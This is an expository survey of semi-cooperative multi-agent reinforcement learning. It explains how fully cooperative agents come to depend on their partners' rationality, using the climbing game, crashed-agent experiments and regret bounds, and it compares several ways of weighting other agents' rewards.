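# Semi-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Partial Cooperation and Dependence on the Rationality of Others

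## Markov games and the two standard objectives

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be robots, units in a video game or simulated drivers. The designer chooses what each agent should maximise, which is usually either its own reward or the reward of the whole group. Semi-cooperative agents have their own rewards but also give some weight to the rewards of others.

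### From one learner to a Markov game

A single robot in a warehouse observes the state of the warehouse at each time step, including the robot's position and the waiting parcels. It then takes an action, such as driving forward or picking up a parcel, and receives a number called the reward. The reward might be +1 for each parcel delivered, minus a small penalty for each time step. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to improve the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. A policy can involve chance, in which case it gives each possible action a probability.

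A detour now may make two deliveries possible later, so the robot maximises its return rather than just its next reward. The return is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery three steps away counts for about 0.73 of a delivery now.

Now put a second robot into the same aisles. What happens next depends on what both robots do, and so does the reward that each of them collects. The usual model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, trace back to Shapley's work of 1953. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six ingredients:

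- a set of agents
- a set of states
- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of every next state for every combination of actions
- a reward function for each agent
- a discount factor

At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own reward. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, and each agent's expected return depends on the whole joint policy. Often a robot sees only part of the state, such as the aisle it is in, and its policy has to choose actions based on that partial view.

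Learning is harder here than for a single robot because both robots are learning at the same time. A route that worked well for robot 1 early in training may fail later because robot 2 now uses it too. An agent can ignore this and treat its partner as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues note that such independent learners sometimes do well in practice, but in general their policies are not guaranteed to converge.

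### Selfish and fully cooperative agents

A single formula covers both standard objectives. Write r_i for the reward that the environment gives to agent i, and let agent i maximise

u_i = r_i + w × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

The weight w is how much one unit of another agent's reward counts relative to one unit of the agent's own. At w = 0, agent i is selfish and only its own reward counts. At w = 1, all agents share the same objective, the sum of everyone's rewards (the group reward), so they are fully cooperative. Some papers use the average reward instead of the sum, which divides the group reward by the number of agents and leaves the best policies unchanged.

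Suppose robot 1 arrives at a one-lane aisle while robot 2 is coming through from the far end. If robot 1 drives in, robot 2 has to reverse out, and robot 1 gets a return of 5 while robot 2 gets 1. If robot 1 waits, both get 4. A selfish robot 1 compares 5 with 4 and drives in. A fully cooperative one compares 5 + 1 = 6 with 4 + 4 = 8 and waits.

Maisonhaute and colleagues describe the same split in a foraging task, where two agents collect resources and receive a small penalty at every time step. With one shared reward, the best plan is to divide the resources so that total travel is short. With individual rewards, an agent can do better by first collecting the resources close to the other agent, even though collecting everything then takes longer.

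For a warehouse with one owner, w = 1 seems the obvious choice, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) names a fleet of warehouse robots as a typical case of pure common interest. Incentives quickly diverge, though, once individual performance also counts. In the review's football example, a player who gets a bonus for each goal they score may shoot when they would otherwise have passed. The group reward is also only one measure of how well a group does. Because it is a sum, it does not reflect how the rewards are distributed among the agents, and the review mentions alternatives such as the reward of the worst-off agent.

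### Best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

To predict what selfish agents will do, game theory starts from the best response, a policy that maximizes an agent's expected return given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one Nash equilibrium, but it may have several, and some may be better than others, even when all agents share one reward. For example, suppose two robots must meet to hand over a parcel, and their shared reward is 10 if both choose the left aisle, 6 if both choose the right, and 0 if they miss each other. Both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria, because a robot that switches alone reduces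 the reward to 0. The best joint policy of a fully cooperative team is always an equilibrium, but the team can learn a worse one and stay there.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Nash equilibrium is a reasonable prediction if all agents are rational and can reason without limit about one another's reasoning. Real learning agents may manage only a few rounds of this, so a policy that does well against the partners they will actually meet can be a more sensible goal than an equilibrium policy.

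The best-known example of selfish play going wrong is the prisoner's dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, but when both testify, each serves a year longer than if both had kept silent.

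Rewards are easier to work with than prison years. A common set of payoffs is 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives the pair a total of 2, while mutual cooperation would give them 6.

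When w = 1, each player maximises the total, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if exactly one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is then better whether the other player cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2). Changing the objective therefore removes the problem without changing the rules of the game.

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which individually rational choices leave the group worse off than mutual cooperation would. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard test for social dilemmas based on four payoffs: R (reward for mutual cooperation), P (punishment for mutual defection), T (temptation, for defecting against a cooperator) and S (sucker, for cooperating with a defector). Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S),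 and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 meet all these conditions, though the third only narrowly (6 > 5).

### Dilemmas that last many steps

In the table, cooperation is a single move, but a warehouse robot may cooperate by keeping to one side, clearing its empty crates and waiting at junctions. It has to learn all of these behaviours, and it may do them more or less consistently. Leibo and colleagues account for this with the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies in a Markov game. The payoffs R, P, S and T are the long-run returns when agents play such policies against each other, and the game is a sequential social dilemma if these returns pass the test above.

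Their main example, Gathering, puts two selfish learners in a small grid world with apples. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other player from the game for a set number of steps. The shooter gets no reward for this but can then collect apples without competition. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less often when apples were plentiful.

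To test whether this was a formal social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues treated policies from the peaceful settings as cooperators and those from the aggressive settings as defectors, then averaged the returns for every pairing. Most of the settings that passed the test were prisoner's dilemmas. They involved greed, because removing the rival frees up all the apples, and fear, because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one keeps getting removed.

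The four payoffs don't show how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the harder skill is aiming a beam at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack, and that agents use the extra capacity to learn the harder skill. These were two-player games with very small networks, and the researchers had to decide for themselves which policies counted as cooperating and which as defecting. Still, the experiments are evidence that agents have to learn how to cooperate and can't simply choose to.

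The definition also extends to larger groups. Du and colleagues compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Payoffs must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and defectors must receive a higher payoff than cooperators either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

### Training a team on one reward

Full cooperation removes the conflict of interest but introduces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared reward. If robot 1 drives away from a waiting parcel just as robot 2 delivers one, both receive the same positive reward, and robot 1 may learn that driving away was a good idea. The shared reward can also let an agent do little while its partners earn the reward, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

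Training usually happens in a simulator, and a common remedy takes advantage of this. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations and actions during training. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. QMIX and COMA are two standard methods of this kind, and both assume a single reward for the whole team (w = 1).

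*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent a network that uses the agent's own observations and past actions to compute an action value Q_i, which estimates the return that follows from an action. A second network uses the full state to mix the agents' values into one value for the team, Q_tot. The mixing weights are never negative, so raising any Q_i never lowers Q_tot (∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0). The agents can therefore find the joint action with the highest Q_tot by each picking the action with their own highest value, without searching through all the combinations.

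On combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, QMIX beat both independent learners and an earlier method that adds up the agents' values. Because of its restriction, however, QMIX cannot exactly represent a case in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. The parcel handover is an example, since going left is the best action only if the partner also goes left. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cautions that some problems do not factor in the way QMIX requires.

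COMA, described in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), addresses credit assignment. During training, a central "critic", a network that evaluates actions, estimates the value of the agents' joint action. For each agent, COMA then subtracts a baseline from this value. The baseline is the average value over all the actions available to that agent, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose each one, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose the critic estimates the joint value at 10 when robot 1 turns left and 6 when it turns right, and robot 1's policy picks each half the time. The baseline is 8, so turning left earns a credit of +2 and turning right a credit of −2, regardless of how much robot 2 contributed.

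Both methods take w = 1 as given. At the one-lane aisle, robot 1 gets 5 + w for driving in and 4 + 4w for waiting, so it waits when w exceeds one third. Raising w from there to 1 does not change that decision, but it makes robot 1's learning depend more on rewards that its own actions may not have affected. What objectives lie between the selfish and the fully cooperative one, and when does a group do better with one of them than with either extreme?

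## Why fully cooperative agents depend on their partners' rationality

A fully cooperative agent can do badly when its partners behave differently than they did in training, which is one reason to look for objectives between the two extremes. Such an agent learns to do its share of a job and leave the rest to others. If the others don't do the rest, its share may be worth little or even do harm.

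### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Training a fully cooperative team means searching for a joint policy with a high group reward.
2. In the best joint policy, each agent's policy is a best response to the policies of the others.
3. A best response to one partner can be a bad response to another, so the team has no guaranteed performance once a partner departs from its policy.

The second step holds because the agents share one reward. If an agent could do better by changing only its own policy, the change would raise the reward of the whole team, and the joint policy would not have been the best one. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives this proof and also works out how a partner's policy enters the learner's problem. Suppose robot 2 follows a fixed policy π_2. Robot 1 then faces an ordinary single-agent problem (a Markov decision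 process), in which the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a_1 is

T_1(s′ | s, a_1) = Σ π_2(a_2 | s) × T(s′ | s, a_1, a_2).

The sum runs over robot 2's possible actions, and T is the transition rule of the original game. Robot 1's expected reward averages over π_2 in the same way. The optimal policy for this single-agent problem is robot 1's best response to π_2. If robot 2 breaks down, π_2 changes, and the transition probabilities and rewards change with it, but robot 1 keeps following the policy that was optimal for the old ones.

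A small game from Garrido-Merchán's proofs shows how much a team can lose when one agent makes a mistake. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. They share a reward of K if both choose 1, 0 if both choose 0, and −P if their choices differ. The best joint policy is for both to choose 1. If one agent chooses 0 by mistake, the reward drops by K + P, and P can be arbitrarily large.

Fully cooperative agents are not guaranteed to perform well when a partner acts irrationally, though many teams will cope well enough. If two robots work in separate halves of a warehouse and one breaks down, the group loses only that robot's deliveries. An agent depends strongly on its partner's rationality when its own action is useless or harmful unless the partner takes the matching action.

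### What counts as a rational partner

For a partner to do its part, three separate conditions have to hold:

- It pursues the shared reward. A robot that belongs to another company may want the aisle for itself.
- It is able to act on that goal. A robot with a flat battery has the right objective but can't carry it out.
- It has settled on the same joint policy as its partners, where several are equally good. When two robots meet head-on, they can both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

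The word "irrational" does not distinguish between these conditions. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) points out that an opponent may look irrational because it assigns different payoffs to the outcomes, because its algorithm only approximates an equilibrium, or because it has computed a different equilibrium. He doubts that the last two should be called irrational, since equilibria are hard to compute and many games have more than one.

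Agents can fail to settle on the same joint policy even when each one is flawless. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run ends with both agents always sending 0. A second, independent run ends with both always sending 1. Each team has a perfect score, but an agent from the first run paired with an agent from the second scores 0. This failure doesn't show up in the training scores, so Garrido-Merchán recommends testing agents in cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

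This problem is easy to overlook because a cooperative game looks like a single-agent one. If every agent sees the full state, a designer can treat the team as one agent that chooses joint actions. Garrido-Merchán shows that this reduction preserves the best achievable value. However, when several joint actions are optimal, the reduction doesn't determine which one each agent will take its own part from. A central controller that commands all the robots can break ties arbitrarily, but robots that choose separately need a common tie-breaking rule or a shared source of random numbers, which the reward doesn't provide.

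*When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) makes a similar point about motion planning. It treats a team as boundedly rational if its members play an equilibrium without coordinating, because that equilibrium may be poor for the team. The paper proposes working out when the agents should communicate to rule out the poor ones.

### The climbing game

How reliable does a partner have to be? Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game that allows an exact answer. In their climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell:

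| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose their first action. But the row agent gets −30 if it chooses its first action and the column agent chooses its second. The row agent's third action is the safe choice, since it never earns less than 0.

Suppose the column agent plays its part, column 1, with probability 1 − e, and otherwise picks one of its other two actions with equal probability. The row agent's expected rewards are then

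- row 1: 11(1 − e) − 30(e/2) + 0(e/2) = 11 − 26e
- row 3: 0(1 − e) + 0(e/2) + 5(e/2) = 2.5e

The two are equal when 11 = 28.5e, so the safe action is better once e exceeds about 0.39.

| Chance that the partner departs (e) | Row 1 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2/3 (all actions equally likely) | −6.3 | 1.7 |

The team loses almost half its expected reward when the partner errs one time in five. Row 1 still remains the right choice until the partner errs nearly two times in five, so depending on a partner is often worth the risk.

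The threshold also depends on which mistakes the partner makes. The safe action becomes better at e ≈ 0.27 if every error is column 2, but only at e ≈ 0.69 if every error is column 3. For evenly spread errors, the column agent's threshold is about 0.35, lower than the row agent's, because its third action earns 6 or 5 when the row agent makes a mistake.

The same arithmetic explains why learners struggle to find the best outcome. Early in training, both agents explore roughly at random, which corresponds to e = 2/3. Each agent's third action then looks best, and Claus and Boutilier found that the learners almost always started there. The row agent then switched to row 2, which earns 6 against column 3, and the column agent followed by switching to column 2, which earns 7. They stayed there because neither could improve on 7 alone. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*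 (2024) describes the best action as "shadowed", because it earns a high reward only if the other agent also takes it often enough.

Most remedies make the agents more optimistic about each other. Claus and Boutilier tried having each agent rate its actions by the reward they would bring if the partner chose the best match. They tested this rule in a second game, which has two best outcomes worth 10 each and a penalty of 10 if the agents aim for different ones. The rule did poorly because agents that each expect the other to follow have no way to choose between the two outcomes. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to match, they reached one of the best outcomes every time.

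Later methods use optimism too. Garrido-Merchán mentions hysteretic learning, which raises value estimates faster than it lowers them, and lenient learning, which ignores some of the worst outcomes. Both replace the average over a partner's behaviour with something closer to the maximum. This makes sense if the partner's mistakes come from exploration that will soon stop, but if they continue after training, it leads an agent to overrate actions that depend on the partner.

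### When a partner crashes

A partner can also stop working altogether. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, tested this in a 10-by-10 grid with two agents and two buttons. The team loses 1 point per step and gains 5 for each button an agent touches. The game ends when the agents have touched both buttons, or after 20 steps. The agents and buttons always start in the same places, and each agent observes only its own location.

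Zhao and colleagues trained one pair of agents for 2 million steps with QMIX, which combines individual action values into a team value, and the pair learned to complete the task. They then made one agent stand still for a whole game. The other agent took the shortest path to the nearby button, as usual, then wandered about without trying to reach the second one. The researchers attribute this to the agents' "excessive reliance on cooperation", because each had learned that touching the nearest button was enough.

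Wandering was a poor choice even by the agent's own objective, because touching the second button would have brought the team 5 points and ended the penalty for each further step. The agent could not see that its partner had crashed, but in principle it could have worked out that something was wrong, because the game would otherwise have ended. It probably failed because this situation hardly ever came up late in training, when the partner reliably reached its button, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do next.

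The experiment is weak evidence because Zhao and colleagues show the agents' paths in only one layout and report no success rates. It clearly illustrates how the dependence can arise, but it does not measure how common the problem is.

Their remedy is a "coach" that makes agents crash during training. At the start of each episode, every agent crashes with probability α. The coach then adjusts this crash rate according to how well the team did:

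α_new = α + ρ × (I − α),

where I is 1 if the team's performance reached a set threshold and 0 if it did not, and ρ is a small step size. With ρ = 0.01, as in the button task, a good result moves the crash rate one hundredth of the way towards 1, and a bad result moves it one hundredth of the way towards 0. Training therefore gets harder only as the team learns to cope. The coach also discards draws in which too many agents crash at once. In the button task, an agent trained this way went on to touch the second button after its partner crashed.

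The researchers also tested the coach on four StarCraft II battles, where crashed units act at random, and this time reported win rates, averaged over five training runs. When each unit had a 10% chance of crashing, the coach raised the win rate from 57% to 79% in a battle of three units against five, and from 44% to 52% in a battle of eight against eight. In another battle, the gain from 69% to 71% was much smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers chose the coach's settings by searching for the values that worked best, which contributed to even the largest gain.

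### Selfish agents depend on others too

The argument so far may seem to single out full cooperation, but selfish agents that play an equilibrium also rely on others to behave rationally. Ganzfried illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can swerve or go straight:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
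| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In one equilibrium, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. If the second driver fails to swerve with probability e, going straight earns the first driver 1 − 11e, while swerving earns −e. Going straight is therefore worse once e exceeds 0.1. A selfish driver in this game can tolerate far fewer errors than the cooperative agent in the climbing game.

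Selfish agents can also settle on different equilibria. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) reports a simulated chase in which the pursuer and the evader each compute an equilibrium separately. In the pursuer's solution the evader turns right at the boundary, but in the evader's own solution it turns left, so the pursuer plans for a move that the evader never makes.

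A maximin strategy maximises an agent's worst-case reward, so it does not assume rational opponents. In Chicken, this means always swerving, which guarantees at least −1. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same, so a selfish agent that plays an equilibrium gets at least its guaranteed value whatever the opponent does. In other games the two strategies can differ, and an equilibrium strategy may then do arbitrarily badly against an opponent that does not play the same equilibrium.

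*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a game with two equilibria in which players who pick between them at random earn less on average than a maximin strategy would guarantee them. But maximin is usually too cautious for a team. In the climbing game, the row agent's maximin strategy is to always play row 3, which guarantees a reward of 0 and gives up any chance of 11.

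Ganzfried proposes a compromise called the safe equilibrium, in which an agent assumes that its opponent acts rationally with probability 1 − ε and does whatever hurts the agent most with probability ε. In Chicken, a driver can play the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves 90% of the time, as long as ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the driver should always swerve. The designer still has to choose ε by guessing how unreliable the other agents will be.

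Any agent that tailors its policy to the expected behaviour of others therefore depends on their rationality, whether or not it is fully cooperative (w = 1).

### The reward or the training partners?

A more specific objection is that the dependence comes from the agents' training partners and has little to do with the shared reward. The button experiment supports this. Zhao and colleagues gave both pairs of agents the same team reward and changed only whether partners crashed during training. Only one pair coped with a crash, so a shared reward is not enough to cause the failure.

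The climbing game supports the same conclusion. Both agents receive the same reward r, so agent i's objective is u_i = r + wr = (1 + w)r. Changing w multiplies every number in the table by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 0.39, and a selfish agent has as much reason to rely on its partner here as a fully cooperative one does.

A shared reward can even lead agents to act cautiously if the training problem includes their partners' unpredictability. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors, and each gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If the team scores −20 for splitting up, following the signals averages −0.4, so the rescuers do better by ignoring them and always entering the same door, which averages 0. If the score for splitting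 up is only −2, following the signals is better, with an average of 5.36.

Still, the shared reward contributes to the agents' dependence on their partners. In the button task, an agent receives the 5 points for the second button even if its partner touches it, so it has no reason to go there itself as long as the partner is reliable. The reward encourages a division of labour, and agents trained with partners that never fail don't learn a fallback. Zhao and colleagues did not train selfish or semi-cooperative agents for comparison, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a lower w would have helped. Training with faulty partners did help in their tests, at least against the kinds of crash the agents had encountered in training.

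### Partners that adapt

An agent could learn about its partner during play instead of preparing for every partner in advance. In the simulated chase, for example, the pursuer can consider several possible equilibria and shift its belief towards those that fit the evader's actions. This is harder when the partner is also adapting to the agent.

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) study this case with two players, Alice and Bob, who play the same matrix game infinitely many times. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek measure her success by her regret, which is how much higher her average payoff would have been if she had always played the best single action and Bob had reacted to that instead.

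Some versions of Bob make regret unavoidable. Suppose Alice and Bob earn 2 if they match on one of two actions and 0 if they don't, and Bob also has a safe action that always gives 1. One version of Bob cooperates on the first action but switches to the safe action forever if Alice ever tries the second. Another version does the reverse. Alice cannot know which Bob she has met, and one wrong move permanently rules out earning 2. The best average she can guarantee is 1.5 instead of 2, by tossing a coin to choose one action and sticking with it.

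Perhaps this Bob is simply too unforgiving. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore restrict Bob to strategies that always allow a fresh start: if Alice commits to an action from now on, her long-run average payoff does not depend on what happened before. They prove that Alice still can't be sure of success. For any learning algorithm she might use, there is a forgiving Bob who causes her regret of at least

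½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

in a game where each player has N ≥ 3 actions, and the players earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. The number δ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, the bound is about 0.32 out of a possible 1. With three, it is only about 0.06.

The proof constructs Bob to exploit Alice's algorithm. If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then matches her only on an action that she was unlikely to choose. If Alice keeps exploring forever, Bob works out how long she is likely to stick with her current action and starts matching her only after that. If she committed to any one action for good, Bob would eventually match her every time and her long-run average payoff would be perfect, but she almost never sticks with an action long enough to discover this. For algorithms that might do either, Loftin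 and Oliehoek combine the two constructions.

This is a worst-case result, and the proof relies on an unusual Bob. He knows Alice's algorithm in detail and acts at random for much of the game, which hardly looks like an attempt to earn the shared reward. For some of Alice's algorithms, no computer program could carry out his strategy. As of 2022, it was still unknown whether some computable algorithm can succeed with every computable forgiving partner. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how often an agent would fail with ordinary partners. But it does rule out a learning method that works with every partner, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about how partners behave.

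Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally. Bob might, for example, use a complicated adaptive strategy only if he expects it to do better than a simple one, given what he believes about Alice. A follow-up paper, *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023), defines a class of rational learners that do well against any partner's observed behaviour and cooperate efficiently with one another. One such learner follows an agreed convention as long as its partner does, and switches to an ordinary learning rule if the partner deviates.

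Even these learners may not cooperate with an outsider. Loftin and colleagues imagine a group whose members begin every game with a secret sequence of moves and immediately fall back on the learning rule if their partner doesn't know it. The members are rational and cooperate well with each other, but a newcomer that is just as capable and willing to cooperate fails their test in the first few moves.

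## What counts as partial cooperation

A semi-cooperative agent gives its own reward a weight of 1 and other agents' rewards a weight w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, a warehouse robot gives up one delivery of its own if the other robots gain more than two deliveries in total.

The definition depends on what an agent maximises, which may not be clear from its behaviour. At the one-lane aisle, robot 1 waits if w exceeds one third, so it waits at w = 0.4, as a fully cooperative robot would, and drives in at w = 0.3, as a selfish one would.

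Behaviour can also be partly cooperative. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) analyses a game in which agents choose how much to contribute. Selfish agents contribute nothing, agents with a modest interest in each other's rewards contribute an intermediate amount, and agents with a stronger interest contribute everything. The paper calls the intermediate contribution "partial cooperation", but the agents that contribute everything may also have w below 1.

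### Deals, tasks and drivers

The term "semi-cooperative" is older than today's multi-agent learning methods and originally described a kind of deal rather than an agent's objective. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, studied negotiation between programs built by different designers. When two programs have goals that cannot both be achieved, they can still make a semi-cooperative deal, in which they work together to reach an intermediate state and then toss a coin to decide which one goes on to achieve its goal. The deal specifies the intermediate state, the joint plan for reaching it, and the probability that the first program wins the toss.

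In one of their examples, two agents rearrange blocks. They want the same block in different places, but both also want to turn over the same stack of two blocks. Reaching its full goal is worth 12 to each agent and costs 10 if it does all the work alone. If they toss a coin at the start, each can expect ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first turn the stack over together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner needs only 2 more to finish, and each can expect ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (The paper prints 4 for this case, which leaves out the loser's share of the joint work. Its own general formula gives 3.)

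Both agents care only about their own utility, so w = 0 throughout. "Semi-cooperative" refers to how far the deal goes before the conflict begins.

*Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses "semi-cooperative" to describe tasks in which each agent may have its own reward function but the agents can gain from cooperating. This includes the prisoner's dilemma but excludes zero-sum games. The agents also have "some willingness to cooperate", expressed by a coefficient β that is 0 for selfish agents. Unlike w, β multiplies the feedback that agents send each other about how a step turned out for them, rather than their rewards.

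In research on driving, "semi-cooperative" describes an objective that gives some weight to others. In *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow*, Buckman, Karaman and Rus (2023) credit Schwarting and colleagues with first modelling human drivers this way. In their own simulations, each driver's objective rewards going fast without colliding or steering too hard, and gives some weight to how well nearby drivers are doing. A driver may change lanes to let a faster car pass, but at other times it puts its own speed first.

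### Mixing in the group's reward

One way to build such an objective is to mix an agent's own reward with the sum of all rewards:

u_i = (1 − α) × r_i + α × (sum of all rewards).

The sum already includes r_i, so the agent's own reward has weight (1 − α) + α = 1 and every other agent's reward has weight α. The mixing coefficient α therefore equals w. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses this form for two agents. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) uses the name Cooperative Reward Shaping for training on a mixture of selfish and social rewards, and gives the sum of all agents' rewards as one example of a social reward.

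Other designers mix in the average:

u_i = (1 − λ) × r_i + λ × (average of all rewards).

Here λ is not equal to w, although the form looks almost the same. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an equivalent arrangement, which it attributes to Chen and Kempe. Each agent puts a fraction λ of its reward into a common fund, and all agents then receive equal parts of the fund. With two agents and λ = 0.8, robot 1 keeps 20% of its reward and gets back half of the 80% it puts in. It ends up with 60% of its own reward and 40% of its partner's, so w = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. For n agents, w = λ / (n − (n − 1)λ).

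### Reward exchange

Willis and colleagues' own proposal leaves out the common fund. In a reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

u_i = s × r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s). An agent that keeps all of its reward (s = 1) is selfish. At s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal part of every reward, which makes the group fully cooperative. If the agents keep less than that, w rises above 1, and each agent gives more weight to every other agent's reward than to its own. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* applies the same arrangement to Markov games, where agents exchange shares of what they earn over an episode.

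With mixing, a designer can change one robot's coefficient without changing the others. In an exchange, the weight robot 1 puts on robot 2's reward depends on how much of that reward robot 2 gives it. Suppose robot 1 gives 40% of its reward to robot 2 and gets nothing back. Robot 1 then maximises 0.6 × r_1, which leads to the same choices as maximising r_1, so it behaves selfishly. Robot 2 maximises r_2 + 0.4 × r_1, so it is semi-cooperative even though it gave nothing.

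Willis and colleagues intend the mechanism to let an agent give others a reason to help it by sharing its reward with them. The agents need a currency that they all value equally and a way to make the contract binding, but they don't need goodwill towards each other.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is an idea from psychology that expresses an agent's attitude to others as an angle. Put the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis of a graph and the other agent's reward on the vertical axis. The angle θ is the direction in which the agent would most like to move. For two drivers, Buckman and colleagues' formula is

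u_1 = cos θ × r_1 + sin θ × r_2.

Dividing by cos θ gives w = tan θ. A driver is selfish at 0°, fully cooperative at 45°, and values only the other driver's reward at 90°. Semi-cooperative drivers have angles between 0° and 45°, and w = 2/3 corresponds to about 33.7°.

With more drivers, Buckman and colleagues add up one such expression for each neighbour. A driver with nine neighbours then counts its own reward nine times and each neighbour's reward once. If its own reward is about the same in every pair and it uses one angle for everyone, then w = tan θ / 9. Even at 45°, the driver gives each neighbour's reward only a ninth of the weight it gives its own.

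The same name also covers a different objective. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the angle sets a target for how rewards are split between an agent and the rest of its group. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty that depends on how far the actual split is from the target. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes both this penalty and a version that projects the rewards onto the chosen direction, as the cosine formula does.

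The two versions can imply different preferences. Suppose an agent with an angle of 33.7° always earns 3 and can choose whether its partner earns 2 or 6. Under the cosine formula it prefers 6, because w is positive, so a higher partner reward is always better. But rewards of 3 and 2 lie at 33.7°, while 3 and 6 lie at 63.4°, so an agent that targets the angle prefers its partner to earn 2, and no fixed w describes it.

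### Converting the coefficients

The table shows how to convert the linear forms. The angle here applies to the average reward of the other agents.

| Form | w with n agents | Setting for w = 2/3 with two agents | w at the same setting with ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing with the sum | α | α = 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Mixing with the average | λ / (n − (n − 1)λ) | λ = 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Reward exchange | (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s) | keep 60% | 0.07 |
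| Angle | tan θ / (n − 1) | 33.7° | 0.07 |

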